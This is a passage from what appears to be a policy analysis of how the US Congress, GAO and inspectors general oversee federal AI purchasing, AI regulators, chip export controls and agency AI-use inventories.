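- It expected most or all of them to go to companies inside China.

Outside analysts had already published estimates of Huawei's output, but a member of Congress could not have looked up the government's figure. That figure was also recent enough to be useful, since it was for the year still under way. Kessler warned the members not to take too much comfort from it because China was catching up quickly.

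Neither fact was about the bureau's performance. Congress could not learn from the estimate how carefully officials checked the buyers named in licence applications, or how many restricted chips had reached China anyway. Kessler also had an interest in a low figure for Huawei, because it made the controls he administered look effective. Members could ask him how the bureau had arrived at 200,000, but they would have needed the underlying intelligence and industry data to check it.

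## What GAO reviews find and how much agencies act on them

When Jeffrey Kessler told a House subcommittee how many AI chips Huawei could make, the members could not check the figure. GAO's auditors might have been able to, because they can read an agency's files and interview its staff. GAO's reviews often produce details that officials would not volunteer in a letter or a hearing. But the reviews take a long time, and agencies do not act on all their recommendations.

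### From a request to a report

GAO received 538 requests for work in fiscal year 2025, according to its *Performance and Accountability Report Fiscal Year 2025*. It gives priority to reviews that Congress has mandated. Brown (2026), in *Fiscal Year 2027 Budget Request*, told senators that these typically make up about half of the work under way, which leaves only the remaining staff for other requests.

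A ranking member can also request a review, and may gain more from it than from a letter to the agency. Once GAO accepts the request, its auditors have the same legal right to the agency's records as they would if a chair had asked.

GAO's *Artificial Intelligence Acquisitions* (2026) is an example of a review that continued after the Senate majority changed. Senators Gary Peters and Thom Tillis wanted to know how agencies buy AI. When the audit began in October 2024, Democrats controlled the Senate and Peters chaired its Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs Committee. By the time GAO published the report in April 2026, Peters was the ranking member and Tillis, a Republican, chaired a Judiciary subcommittee.

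The auditors chose 13 AI purchases at four agencies: the Defense Department, the Department of Homeland Security (DHS), the Department of Veterans Affairs (VA) and the General Services Administration (GSA). They found candidates in news reports and in civilian agencies' public lists of their AI uses, and used a classified list of more than 200 AI activities for the Defense Department. This method can miss a system that an agency has left off its list, although one agency's leaders told the auditors about a recent system missing from its public list.

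The auditors then read 44 contracts and agreements and interviewed the officials in charge. They had picked the 13 purchases to cover a range of uses and contract types, so GAO does not claim the results hold for all federal AI purchases.

GAO sent a draft of the report to the four agencies and to the Commerce Department, whose officials it had also interviewed. The agencies could correct mistakes and say whether they accepted the recommendations. GAO printed the four agencies' replies with the report. After publication, GAO lists each recommendation as open on its website until it confirms that the agency has acted.

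The audit took 18 months, not counting any wait before it began. GAO's *Fiscal Year 2027 Performance Plan* reports timeliness of 98 per cent in fiscal year 2025. But GAO agrees delivery dates with the committees it works for, so a slow review can still count as on time.

### What GAO learned about AI purchases

Officials at the agencies described six kinds of problem.

| Problem | Example |
|---|---|
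| Too few technical experts | VA officials struggled to set criteria for choosing a supplier of software that assesses benefit claims |
| Unclear rights to data | The Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) could not share AI damage assessments with its state partners because it had not bought the rights |
| Slow contracts | VA leaders said a standard contract can take two years to award |
| Vague requirements | The Defense Department first funded Maven, which picks out potential targets in images, without clear requirements, so officials could not hold suppliers to weekly deliveries |
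| Difficult testing | NIST officials said that well-defined, universal AI tests do not exist yet |
| Unpredictable costs | The Army rejected a proposal to charge around $300,000 a year per combat vehicle for AI licences, which would have come to more than $500 million a year |

A member of Congress would have had trouble finding most of this in public sources. Some of it reflects badly on the people who supplied it. For example, FEMA officials admitted that they had not recorded their damage-assessment AI's trouble telling types of dwelling apart.

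GAO's recommendations were much narrower than its findings. It asked each of the four agencies to require staff to record lessons from their AI purchases and submit them to a government-wide collection run by GSA. VA's experience shows why this might help. In January 2023, it retired a program that scanned veterans' survey answers for signs of suicidal thoughts because it decided the improvement over existing tools did not justify the extra cost. VA kept no record of what it had learned, although it had several other AI purchases related to suicide prevention.

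Still, an agency could keep excellent records without gaining any experts. If all four agencies carry out the recommendations, GAO will report complete success on this review, but Congress will not know whether the agencies test their AI any better.

All four agencies agreed to act. DHS said it would update its guidance by July 2026, and k4i's *Federal Agencies Are Buying AI Fast*, an article on a small website, gives VA's target as 1 August. GAO still listed all four recommendations as open in July, but this is weak evidence of whether the agencies kept their promises because the earliest deadline was only just arriving.

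Parts of the report were already out of date when it appeared. GAO had checked the agencies' policies as of September 2025, and the White House had told agencies to update them by 29 December. By February 2026 FEMA had also retired two of the 13 systems, the damage-assessment AI and a tool that helped write plans for reducing disaster risks. Senators who read the report in April could no longer influence how FEMA used either one.

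### How often agencies take GAO's advice

In fiscal year 2025 GAO reported that agencies had implemented 77 per cent of its past recommendations, measured over five years. That is a high rate for advice that agencies can legally reject, although GAO had aimed for 80 per cent.

The rate had been 70 per cent the year before, when GAO allowed agencies four years instead of five. GAO found that the fifth year adds about four percentage points on average, so more than half of the improvement may come from the extra year.

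A five-year measure is also of little use for judging current AI policy, because the 2025 figure should mostly reflect recommendations from about fiscal year 2020, before ChatGPT existed.

GAO has some control over the share of its recommendations that count as implemented, because it chooses what to recommend and decides when an agency has done enough. An agency is more likely to agree to write a new training manual than to reorganise itself, but the two recommendations count equally. GAO does make harder recommendations too. It credits one, that the Small Business Administration do more to prevent fraud in its pandemic loans, with saving $16.6 billion.

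The larger problem is that agencies may agree to do what they had already planned. To measure GAO's influence, researchers would need to compare problems that GAO reviewed with similar problems that it did not, much as Feinstein did for hearings. The 77 per cent figure does not come from such a comparison. It shows how often agencies and GAO end up agreeing, so it is an upper limit on the share of recommendations that agencies carried out because of GAO.

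The rate can also understate GAO's influence. An agency may fix a problem while GAO is still reviewing it, leaving GAO nothing to recommend. Congress can turn GAO's advice into law, so an agency that ignores a recommendation may later be legally required to follow it. Brown counted more than 30 provisions in the fiscal year 2026 spending bills that gave agencies instructions based on GAO's work.

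### What happened to 35 recommendations on AI

In December 2023, GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (2023) made 35 recommendations to 19 agencies, most of them about how the government manages its own AI. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025) reported that by July 2025, three agencies had implemented a total of four. GAO's web page for the 2023 report still listed four recommendations as closed and 31 as open in April 2026, although its notes on each one date from 2024.

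| What GAO asked for | Recommendations | Closed |
|---|---|---|
| A complete and accurate list of the agency's AI uses | 15 | 0 |
| A plan to make AI uses comply with a 2020 executive order, or retire them | 10 | 0 |
| Work on agencies' powers to regulate AI | 5 | 1 |
| Better planning for staff with AI skills | 3 | 2 |
| Government-wide guidance on AI, and a public timetable for it | 2 | 1 |
| Total | 35 | 4 |

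The rate of four out of 35, or 11 per cent, is not directly comparable with the 77 per cent rate, because agencies had had 19 months instead of five years. But many of the tasks were small, and several agencies missed dates they had set themselves. The Commerce Department, which runs the federal AI testing centre and the export control bureau, promised to correct its list of AI uses by 30 September 2024 and to finish its plan for complying with the executive order by 30 December. As of July 2025, GAO had not credited it with doing either. Harris (2025), in *Veterans Affairs*, told a House subcommittee that VA had not corrected its list by September 2025 either.

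Even the count of four successes overstates GAO's influence. Two involved the Office of Personnel Management, which handles federal employment policy. GAO recommended that it list the programmes that let federal employees work temporarily in other posts, and report on how to use them to spread AI skills. By the time GAO published this advice, the office said it had already compiled the list and was finishing the report. The auditors' questions may have sped up the work, but the published recommendations came too late to prompt it.

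The third went to the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House office that oversees agencies' spending and management. GAO told it to publish a timetable for its AI guidance, and OMB disagreed. In October 2023, after GAO had sent out its draft, President Biden issued an executive order that set deadlines for the guidance. GAO later decided that the order fulfilled the recommendation. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, but GAO still listed the recommendation among the four successes that July. A closed recommendation shows that an agency once met the request, but the change may not have lasted.

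The best evidence that GAO reviews influence agencies comes from the Transportation Department. In April 2024, four months after GAO's report, the department sent OMB a plan for regulating uses of AI, based on a review of its legal powers. White House guidance had already called for such a plan, but GAO had found that the department had not produced one.

The count may also understate some agencies' progress. The Environmental Protection Agency said it had corrected its list of AI uses but did not send GAO a copy, so the recommendation stayed open. GAO's count treats OMB as if it had done nothing on general AI guidance, although OMB had done most of what GAO wanted and lacked only a template for agencies' plans.

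Some of GAO's other advice on AI has worked. GAO's list of achievements for fiscal year 2025 includes a recommendation that DHS set up procedures to check an AI tool that detects personal information.

### Few reviews of how agencies regulate AI

GAO has published little about how well agencies regulate AI that companies make or sell. Its April 2026 summary of its earlier AI work does not mention a review of a regulator. The summary does mention agencies' lists of AI uses, AI in national security, generative AI, AI's effects on safety and the environment, and a guide to using AI responsibly.

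More recent work has a similar focus. Revolving Door Project's *The U.S. Government Isn't Prepared To Protect Us From Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes a March 2026 GAO report on the dangers AI poses to personal data. The report examined OMB's guidance to agencies on using AI. GAO's examples of its planned work for fiscal years 2026 and 2027 include no review of AI regulation.

Five of the 35 recommendations GAO made in 2023 come closest to addressing how agencies regulate AI. GAO asked a White House science office to tell agencies whether they had to plan for regulating AI, and asked the Departments of Agriculture, Homeland Security, the Interior and Transportation to review their powers and submit plans. Only Transportation, the parent department of the highway safety agency, had done so by July 2025. Such a plan shows that a department knows its powers over AI, but not whether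 it uses them well.

GAO does review other parts of these regulators' work. Its list of high-risk federal activities includes overseeing medical products, which is largely the job of the Food and Drug Administration, and protecting technologies critical to national security. GAO also credits its reviews with prompting the highway safety agency to set up pedestrian safety tests for new cars in December 2024, about four years after one of those reviews, from 2020. This is better evidence of how GAO reviews might affect AI regulation than any of the purchasing reviews, because the agency changed how it tests other people's products.

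If GAO reviewed Commerce's AI testing centre, it could find out which models the centre tested, when it finished and whether its staff raised concerns that never reached Congress. GAO would have a harder time finding out whether the tests missed a dangerous ability. In the purchasing review, the auditors relied on contracts, other documents and interviews, and did not report running any of the 13 systems. To check the centre's results independently, GAO would need experts who could repeat the tests and a developer willing to let them use the model.

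### When agencies refuse to cooperate

All of this assumes that agencies cooperate with GAO. NOTUS's *The Trump Administration Keeps Ghosting Its Congressional Watchdog* (2026) reports that GAO's leaders told staff in May 2026 that they had met "significant access issues" since President Trump returned to office. They named OMB, the Commerce Department and three others as particularly uncooperative. Some agencies refused because a ranking member had asked for the review, and some withheld records they had readily provided in the past.

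The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, which polices lenders, refused to cooperate with a GAO review for much of 2025, so the auditors used filings from a lawsuit, official notices and press releases. Senator Elizabeth Warren, Representative Maxine Waters and three other Democrats had asked GAO whether the bureau could still perform its legal duties while the administration was dismissing many of its staff. Mark Paoletta, a Trump appointee at the bureau, objected that the work had begun "at the behest of hyper-partisan Democrat members".

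An aide to any of the five Democrats could have read the same documents. The auditors may have put them together more expertly, but they could not give Congress a look at the bureau's own records, which was what it most needed from GAO.

NOTUS found that earlier administrations had resisted too. Biden's Education Department regularly delayed giving GAO information about the form students use to apply for financial aid. After members of Congress intervened, GAO exposed errors that had led to 432,000 fewer applications. In another review under Biden, none of 12 generals, admirals and senior civilians at the Defense Department would talk to the auditors.

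GAO's general counsel, Edda Emmanuelli Perez, told NOTUS that the office was still getting what it needed for most of its work. But GAO doesn't count the reviews in which it has trouble getting information, so nobody can tell how common refusals are or whether they are becoming more frequent. Delays also make reviews more expensive, even when the records eventually arrive.

The Commerce Department's place on the list matters most for AI, because GAO would need its cooperation to review the AI testing centre or the export control bureau. Commerce officials still gave interviews for the 2025 report on federal AI requirements and for the AI purchasing review, and the department commented on a draft of the purchasing review. GAO asked little about Commerce's own performance in these reviews, so the department may be less helpful if GAO investigates why it approved a particular chip export.

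OMB and the White House science office declined to meet with GAO's auditors for the 2025 report, although the science office sent written comments. GAO had started that review on its own authority, so a request from Democrats cannot explain the refusals.

When an agency resists, GAO's leaders have told staff to consider requesting less information and to track missed deadlines. If that fails, staff can involve their supervisors or ask members of Congress to pressure the agency.

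GAO can also sue an agency for records. The comptroller general, who heads GAO, first sends the agency a formal demand. If the agency does not produce the records within 20 days, the comptroller general can report this to Congress and the president, wait another 20 days and then sue. The president or the director of OMB can block a suit over some internal advice and law enforcement records by certifying that releasing them would substantially impair the government's work. The director can do this even when the suit is against OMB.

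GAO tested this power in 2002, when Comptroller General David Walker sued Vice President Dick Cheney for an energy policy task force's records. A federal judge dismissed the case that December because Walker lacked standing, an issue the Democrats later faced in *Maloney v. Murphy*. GAO did not appeal. In 2017 Congress passed a law confirming that GAO may sue for agency records, but another judge might still decide that the comptroller general has not suffered the injury required for standing.

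The judge in the Cheney case noted that no congressional committee had requested or subpoenaed the documents. A committee chair who wanted GAO to win a similar case in 2027 could first subpoena the same records. When requests come from the new Democratic chairs, agencies will also be unable to argue that a ranking member's request doesn't count.

### GAO's staff, money and use of AI

GAO will have fewer people for this work. Congress gave it about $812 million for fiscal year 2026, the same as the year before, and GAO asked for $860 million for 2027. Even with that increase, rising costs will reduce its staff to the equivalent of 3,210 full-time employees, 10 per cent fewer than at the end of fiscal year 2024.

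Gene Dodaro retired as head of GAO in December 2025, at the end of a 15-year term, and Orice Williams Brown was acting comptroller general in 2026. The president nominates a permanent head and the Senate must confirm the nominee, so an administration that has refused to give GAO records can influence who will ask for them next.

GAO set up a science and technology team in 2019 to help Congress understand new inventions. The team carries out audits, writes two-page summaries and produces longer technology assessments that set out policy options. Brown's testimony lists 44 finished or ongoing assessments since 2019, eight of them with AI in the title, on subjects such as AI in medical diagnosis and the commercial development of generative AI. The team can help a committee understand what an AI regulator is doing, but judging by their titles, none of the assessments checks how well a regulator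 does its job.

GAO's *AI Strategy*, published in August 2026, is a plan for using AI in the agency's own work. It covers governance, project selection, data and computing systems, training, and the monitoring of costs and results. GAO rates its progress on data and computing systems as "foundational", the lowest of three levels, and on the other areas as "developing", the middle level. It brought back the post of chief technology officer in June. It still has to work out how to track the costs and results of its AI projects.

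The plan requires a person to review any AI-generated material before auditors use it. Auditors must also disclose that they used AI and trace the material to sources they can verify. These checks will take time, but GAO's influence over agencies depends mostly on its reputation for accuracy. An invented quotation in one report could give an agency an excuse to dismiss the next report.

As of March 2026, GAO had five AI tools in regular use. One extracts specific information from large collections of documents, and another finds passages in legislation that require GAO to conduct a review. A general AI assistant for its staff was still a prototype, more than three years after ChatGPT's public release.

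These tools could reduce the time auditors spend reading. In a review like the one on AI purchases, software could pick out the data rights and testing terms in all 44 contracts within minutes, and a person could then check the results. The auditors would still have to get the contracts, interview officials and wait for agencies to comment on the draft.

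## What inspectors general can see, and how independent they are

An inspector general's staff work in the same department year after year, so they learn which office keeps which files, while GAO's auditors come from outside to study one subject and then leave. *Three Essays on Congressional Governance in the 21st Century*, a draft dissertation (Kinnard 2026), puts the combined workforce of inspector general offices at roughly 14,000 in 2024, about four times GAO's.

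### Access to records and staff

The Inspector General Act of 1978 gives each inspector general a right to all records on the department's programmes. An agency cannot withhold a document from its inspector general because it contains internal discussions or bears on a lawsuit, as House Oversight Committee Democrats (2025) reminded the Homeland Security Secretary in a letter. Justice Department officials cited both reasons when explaining to GAO why they were slow to reply to Congress.

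Inspectors general can also subpoena documents from companies, though not from other federal agencies. The Commerce Department's inspector general could therefore read CAISI's unfinished test reports and staff emails, and subpoena a developer for its correspondence with CAISI.

Employees, contractors and the public can report problems directly to inspectors general. In the six months to March 2026, the Transportation Department's Office of Inspector General (DOT OIG) received 1,335 messages through its hotline. DOT OIG's *Semiannual Report to Congress* (2026) also describes a senior official who retaliated against a whistleblower. The department removed the official, partly because of the investigators' findings. A CAISI engineer who thought a manager had hidden a bad test result could report it through the Commerce inspector general's hotline.

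### What they must tell Congress

Twice a year, each inspector general sends the agency's head a report on the previous six months. The head must forward it to Congress within 30 days and may add comments. The report covers serious problems, completed audits, misconduct by senior officials, and any attempt by the agency to interfere with the auditors or refuse them information. Congress should therefore learn if an agency obstructs its inspector general. But the report covering April to September is not due in Congress until the end of November, so an incident in early April can take almost eight months to appear.

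The law provides a faster route for "particularly serious or flagrant" problems. The inspector general reports these to the agency's head at once, and the head has seven days to pass the report to Congress. By comparison, the FBI took an average of 75 days to answer an oversight letter. Inspectors general have seldom used this power. They can use it only for problems they know about, so if CAISSI's own staff overlooked a dangerous ability in a model, the inspector general would probably have nothing to report.

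### Who appoints and removes them

The president nominates about half of the 74 inspectors general, including those of every cabinet department, and the Senate confirms them. The inspectors general for Commerce, Transportation, and Health and Human Services cover four of the five AI bodies. Agency heads appoint the other inspectors general, and the FTC chooses its own.

The law requires the president to choose inspectors general without regard to party, for their integrity and skill in fields such as auditing, law and investigation. For decades the Senate rarely contested the nominations. Kinnard found that only three of the 244 nominees between 1981 and 2025 faced significant opposition in a recorded vote.

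A cabinet secretary cannot dismiss the department's inspector general, but the president can. Since 2022 the law has required the president to give Congress 30 days' notice and detailed reasons specific to the case.

### Whether agencies act on the advice

The Department of Transportation's Office of Inspector General had 562 open recommendations at the end of September 2025 and 628 six months later. It made 119 new ones in between, so it must have closed about 53. At that rate, the department would need about six years to clear the list, even with no new recommendations. The oldest reports on the list date from 2014.

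Some of these recommendations are open only because the work takes time, and two-thirds of the new ones came from financial audits, which are mostly about accounts. Still, the department commented on every draft audit within 60 days, so it responds to audits much faster than it carries out their recommendations.

### Why savings per dollar says little about AI

Inspectors general often defend their budgets by pointing to the money they save. The usual figure for fiscal year 2024 is $18 for every dollar spent on them. Their own council calculates this by adding the potential savings identified in audits to the money from investigations, then dividing by the offices' combined budgets. Kinnard cites an earlier Brookings estimate of $13.41 for 2010 to 2014.

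The Department of Transportation's Office of Inspector General (DOT OIG) claims a return of $25 for every dollar spent on it in fiscal year 2025. DOT OIG's *Semiannual Report to Congress* (2026) for the second half of that year explains that the total includes fines, forfeitures, recovered payments, court-ordered restitution and savings that auditors have recommended. The department may never make those savings, and restitution goes to crime victims, so it often does not return money to taxpayers. Restitution made up $1.22 billion of the $1.25 billion that the office credited to its investigations between October 2025 and March 2026.

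The return also depends heavily on when a few large cases end. In the second half of fiscal year 2025, DOT OIG reported about $553 million in financial results. Half of its annual budget was about $58 million, so the return was roughly $9.50 per dollar. For the whole year to reach $25, the first half must have returned about $40 per dollar, and a gap that large is very unlikely to reflect a change in how well the staff worked.

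The figure is close to useless for AI regulation. DOT OIG's most relevant work on automated driving is probably its 2023 audit of how the highway safety agency investigates defective cars, and DOT OIG (2023) lists that audit's financial value as $0. If the audit led the agency to find a fatal fault in driving software a year sooner, the return would still be counted as zero. CAISSI's budget is so small that even an auditor who found a great deal of waste there could save little money.

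An office that wants a high return has reason to spend its time on road-building grants and contracts instead. In the year to March 2026, DOT OIG published 46 audit reports, and only one was about the highway safety agency. The office may have had other reasons for that choice, such as the aviation problems covered in nine of the reports.

### How Congress directs their work

Inspectors general have estimated that 60 to 80 per cent of their work is requested by Congress or required by law. Members of Congress could abuse this influence, for example by sending auditors only to agencies run by the other party. Kinnard looked for signs of such abuse in three places.

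| What Kinnard measured | Period | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Inspectors general's budgets | 2006–2023 | No consistent effect of party or ideology |
| Instructions to investigate and report back, in appropriations committees' reports | 2005–2024 | More for agencies that GAO considered at high risk of waste or fraud; no clear effect of opposing the president |
| Invitations to testify to the two main oversight committees | 2005–2022 | About 5.3 more witnesses a year under Republican control |

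Kinnard suggests that members avoid politicising the audits because an auditor both parties trust is more useful to them at a hearing. The evidence fits that explanation, but many estimates are too imprecise to rule out moderate political effects. The study measures what Congress asked for, so it can't show whether inspectors general did the work or found anything.

Medical products and sensitive technologies are on GAO's high-risk list, so if the pattern holds, appropriations committees should be fairly willing to order audits of how the FDA reviews AI software and how Commerce controls chip exports.

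### Audits of the office that investigates car defects

The Office of Defects Investigation at the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) decides whether vehicle faults, including those in automated driving systems, are serious enough for a recall. The Department of Transportation's Office of Inspector General (DOT OIG) has audited it repeatedly, so these audits are the best example of an inspector general checking a body that regulates AI.

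| Published | What the auditors examined | Main finding |
|---|---|---|
| June 2015 | How NHTSA finds defects, after General Motors recalled cars with faulty ignition switches | Poor data analysis, and too few trained staff |
| February 2016 | Whether NHTSA had kept promises it made after a 2011 audit | Staff did not consistently follow many of the changes |
| July 2018 | How NHTSA monitors recalls, including those of Takata airbags | It did not follow its own procedures when too few owners had their cars repaired |
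| May 2023 | How NHTSA investigates defects | 33 of 35 investigations missed their time targets |
| July 2025 | How NHTSA investigates unusual crashes | It lacked adequate procedures in important areas |

These audits began in different ways. The Transportation Secretary requested the 2015 audit, according to Automotive Fleet's *DOT Audit Criticizes Federal Safety Investigations* (2015). Congress required the next major review in a law passed in December 2015, but the inspector general did not publish it until two and a half years later (DOT OIG 2018). The inspector general started the 2023 audit without being asked.

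That audit ran from May 2021 to March 2023. DOT OIG's *NHTSA Has Not Fully Established and Applied Its Risk-Based Process* (2023) examines 27 investigations from 2018 and 2019 and eight from 2021. NHTSA aims to finish a preliminary evaluation, the usual first stage, in 120 days. The preliminary evaluations in the older group had been open for an average of 617 days, and those from 2021 for an average of 296.

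This apparent improvement may not be real, because half of the 2021 investigations were still open when the auditors counted, and they'd had less time to run late. The auditors also chose the eight cases themselves instead of sampling at random.

The auditors then looked at 182 possible defects that NHTSA was deciding whether to investigate. Staff were supposed to give each one a priority score, but 41 per cent had none, including reports of fires and fuel leaks. The auditors followed up ten of the highest-scoring issues. More than eight months later, NHTSA was still reviewing five of them, including three it had rated at its most serious level.

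Some of the findings could have come only from reading the files and talking to staff. In one case, NHTSA decided not to open an investigation because it thought the manufacturer had agreed to act. Four months later, the manufacturer had done nothing and could not recall the discussion. The only record of some meetings was one investigator's handwritten notes, which colleagues could not use. If Congress had sent a letter asking whether NHTSA consulted manufacturers, the agency would probably have truthfully answered yes without mentioning these problems.

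The auditors found little about automated driving itself. NHTSA staff said an issue might get special attention if it involved driver assistance systems or appeared in the news, but the agency had no written definition of a "high-interest" topic. In one division, more than half of the issues opened between October 2021 and April 2022 concerned a single manufacturer whose cars had driver assistance systems. The auditors did not test the cars or judge whether NHTSA had missed a dangerous fault.

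NHTSA's deputy head, Sophie Shulman, replied that missing an internal deadline did not make the agency's safety work inadequate. According to Insurance Journal's *Report Says NHTSA Fails to Meet Internal Timelines in Defect Probes* (2023), she said the agency did not wait for an investigation to end before making manufacturers fix defects. This is a reasonable defence, since manufacturers had recalled the vehicles in many of the sampled cases, but it does not excuse the missing records.

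NHTSA fully accepted 10 of the 12 recommendations and asked the auditors to close seven as soon as they published the report. Earlier audits give a reason to be cautious about such promises. DOT OIG closed a 2011 recommendation in June 2012, after NHTSA changed its database to track the review of each complaint. By 2016 NHTSA had completed every action it had promised after the 2011 audit. But DOT OIG (2016) found that staff did not consistently apply the changes for six of the recommendations, meaning that they applied them in fewer than 90 per cent of the cases the auditors checked. Poor record-keeping was still one of the main problems in 2023.

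The same office now also investigates driverless cars. On 3 September 2026 Tesla began commercial service in Austin, Texas, with its Cybercab, which has no steering wheel or pedals. NHTSA's *Tesla Cybercab FMVSS Certification* (2026) records that the office opened an inquiry the same day into how Tesla had certified that the car met federal safety standards. The office is also examining Waymo's cars after a December 2025 recall meant to stop them from passing stopped school buses.

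NHTSA classed the Cybercab inquiry as an audit query. The audit queries in the auditors' 2018–2019 sample had been open for an average of 1,053 days. If this one takes as long, it will end in July 2029. But the older cases concerned different subjects, such as late reports to NHTSA, and the prompt start suggests that the office is giving the Cybercab more attention.

### The dismissals of January 2025

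On 24 January 2025, four days after returning to office, President Trump dismissed 17 inspectors general in identical two-sentence emails that cited "changing priorities". AM 920 The Answer's *Federal judge refuses to reinstate eight former inspectors general fired by Trump* reports that he dismissed the inspectors general of all but two cabinet departments. He did not give Congress the 30 days' notice or the detailed reasons that the law requires. The White House called the dismissed inspectors general "rogue, partisan bureaucrats", according to Government Executive (2025).

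Eight of the fired inspectors general sued. In September 2025 Judge Ana Reyes ruled that it was "obvious" Trump had broken the law, CBS News reported, but she refused to give them their jobs back. Bloomberg Law's *Inspectors General Fired by Trump Denied Order to Resume Work* (2025) quotes her as saying that being unable to work for 30 days "is not irreparable harm". She put off deciding on back pay because the Supreme Court was considering a related case about Trump's dismissal of an FTC member.

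The ruling leaves the notice requirement with little force. A president who ignores it can remove an inspector general immediately, and the courts may do no more than award some pay later. Congress then loses the month it would have had to question the decision while the inspector general was still at work.

Two later removals followed soon after criticism of the administration. In February 2025 Trump dismissed Paul Martin, the inspector general of the US Agency for International Development, a day after his office reported on harm from the administration's foreign aid cuts. In June Trump replaced the acting inspector general of the Education Department. Her office had recently told congressional committees that the department was withholding documents, had cancelled interviews with its staff and wanted its lawyers present at any new interviews. The timing does not prove that the criticism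 led to the removals, but other inspectors general will have noticed it.

The Education Department's inspector general had a clear legal right to the documents but still did not have all of them by July. The Transportation Department's Office of Inspector General reported no interference and no unreasonable refusals between April 2025 and March 2026. So access seems to vary a good deal between departments, although an office's acting head who fears dismissal might also be slower to report a problem.

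### Fewer staff and temporary leaders

Inspectors general have also lost staff, partly because the administration offered federal employees incentives to resign. By May 2025 the Education Department's office had lost 20 per cent of its staff since the start of fiscal year 2024. The Treasury's office expected to be 31 per cent smaller than in 2024. The health department's office, which audits the FDA, expected to have nearly 16 per cent fewer people than in 2020. House Oversight Committee Democrats collected these figures from the offices.

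The cuts at Transportation are more recent. DOT OIG had about 395 staff in fiscal year 2025. Its 2027 budget request of $104.8 million, 10 per cent less than in 2025, would pay for about 350.

Several offices also lacked a permanent leader in 2026. When Behm testified to a House subcommittee in March (*Oversight of Department of Transportation Programs and Activities*, 2026), he was a deputy carrying out the inspector general's duties at the Transportation Department. In December, Duane Townsend, a senior official, was doing the same at Commerce. These two offices oversee NHTSA, CAISI and the export control bureau.

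An acting inspector general has the same legal access to records as a permanent one. But the Senate has not confirmed that person for the job, and the president can choose a replacement without waiting for the Senate, as Trump did at the Department of Education.

### Lofgren's request about Nvidia

After her October complaint about Commerce's silence, Zoe Lofgren wrote to Townsend on 2 December 2026. He had recently announced an evaluation of how the export control bureau oversees advanced computing chips, and she asked him to extend it to Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick and his senior officials.

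House Science Committee Democrats' *Ranking Member Lofgren Urges Commerce IG to Investigate Trump Administration Conflicts* (2026) lists her questions. They include:

- whether Lutnick told Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the bureau, to intervene on Nvidia's behalf in an investigation involving a company called Megaspeed
- whether Lutnick gave private information about Nvidia or export controls to Cantor Fitzgerald, a financial firm to which he has connections
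- whether Commerce tracks the investments of officials who make export control decisions
- whether President Trump or his close family traded Nvidia shares in the past two years.

These are questions rather than findings, and Lofgren's statement does not establish that anyone acted improperly.

Townsend can examine Commerce's files whether or not Lutnick replies to Lofgren, and her being in the minority does not limit his powers. A request to him therefore has an advantage over another letter to the department. But he can turn her down and keep the evaluation as he planned it, take up only some of the questions, or open a separate investigation on his own timetable. Her request would not bind him even if she were already the committee's chair.

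He may also be unable to get some of the answers. He could search Commerce's records for messages between Lutnick and Kessler, and he could subpoena documents from Cantor Fitzgerald. But he could not subpoena the White House, and Commerce's files would have little about the Trump family's share trades unless those trades influenced its decisions.

An inspector general's inquiry can have serious consequences for a cabinet secretary. In October 2018 the Interior Department's inspector general referred an inquiry involving Secretary Ryan Zinke to the Justice Department. Zinke left office soon afterwards, and the *Washington Post* described the referral as the key moment in his loss of White House support. But the Justice Department decides whether to prosecute, as it does with contempt of Congress.

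Townsend's original evaluation may matter more for AI regulation than Lofgren's additions, because it could show how carefully the bureau checks who is buying advanced chips. If it takes two years from start to publication, as the 2023 audit of NHTSA did, Congress will get the results in late 2028. A narrow evaluation could be quicker, but questions about Lutnick, Cantor Fitzgerald and the president's family would probably slow it down.

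## Reports that agencies must file without being asked

Letters, hearings and many audits start with a question, so a legislature may never hear about a problem that nobody thought to ask about. A law can avoid this by requiring an agency to report on a fixed date or after a specified event. The ranking member then gets the same report as the chair, and the agency cannot treat it as a favour. Supporters of continuous measurement like such duties because information keeps arriving while members are busy with other subjects.

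These standing reports take three main forms:

- A periodic report goes to the legislature on a schedule, like the ones inspectors general send twice a year.
- A public register is a list that an agency keeps up to date for anyone to read, such as the federal lists of AI uses.
- An incident report is due within hours or days of an event such as a driverless car crash, and usually goes from a company to a regulator.

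### What agencies must list about their own AI

In December 2020 President Trump ordered federal agencies to list their uses of AI, and two years later Congress wrote the requirement into law. GAO's *Generative AI Use and Management at Federal Agencies* (2025) describes the current White House rules, which require each agency to update its inventory at least once a year, send it to OMB and post a public version on its website. The Defense Department and the intelligence agencies are exempt. Other agencies can withhold uses they consider sensitive and leave out some research and some common commercial products.

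A full entry gives the use's name, purpose, expected benefit and stage of development. The agency must also decide whether the use is "high-impact", for example because it could affect people's privacy or their access to benefits. If it is, the agency must describe how it tests and monitors the use and how people can appeal. Entries for commercial products are much shorter. The US International Trade Commission's *2025 Inventory of AI Use Cases* (2026) records that the commission drafts documents with a Microsoft assistant and has between 1 and 100 licences or users.

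The inventories cover only the government's own AI, so they would not show whether an FDA-approved X-ray program misses tumours, or what CAISI found when it tested a company's model. They are useful here mainly as evidence of whether agencies obey a standing duty to report. This duty should be easy to meet, because each agency is describing its own systems.

### Why the totals are hard to read

GAO found that 11 agencies reported 571 uses of AI in 2023 and 1,110 in 2024. Their uses of generative AI, which produces text, images and other content, rose from 32 to 282. Harris told Congress that the Department of Veterans Affairs went from 40 uses of AI to 229.

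OMB published the government-wide inventory for 2025 on 14 April 2026. It lists 3,611 uses, including 1,818 that agencies had deployed or piloted, according to Global Government Forum's *Number of AI use cases in the US federal government* (2026). Government Executive's *Agencies report over 3,000 AI use cases in 2025* (2026) reports a 105 per cent increase from 1,757 uses in 2024. But Brookings' *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* (2026) reports a 69 per cent increase, which implies a 2024 total of about 2,130. The lower 2024 total may leave out agencies that filed late.

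NASA had one of the two longest lists of AI uses in fiscal year 2022, reported only 18 uses in 2024, and then reported 425 in 2025. Its officials attributed a fall in the 2024 total to a clearer definition of research and development. A spokeswoman said the 2025 increase came from fuller reporting, with no major change in how NASA used AI, according to FedScoop's *Disclosed government AI use increased by 70% in 2025, per OMB*. By Brookings' figures, NASA accounts for more than a quarter of that year's government-wide increase. A member of Congress who looked only at the totals might have thought that NASA had nearly stopped using AI and then sharply increased its use.

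### Missing and late entries

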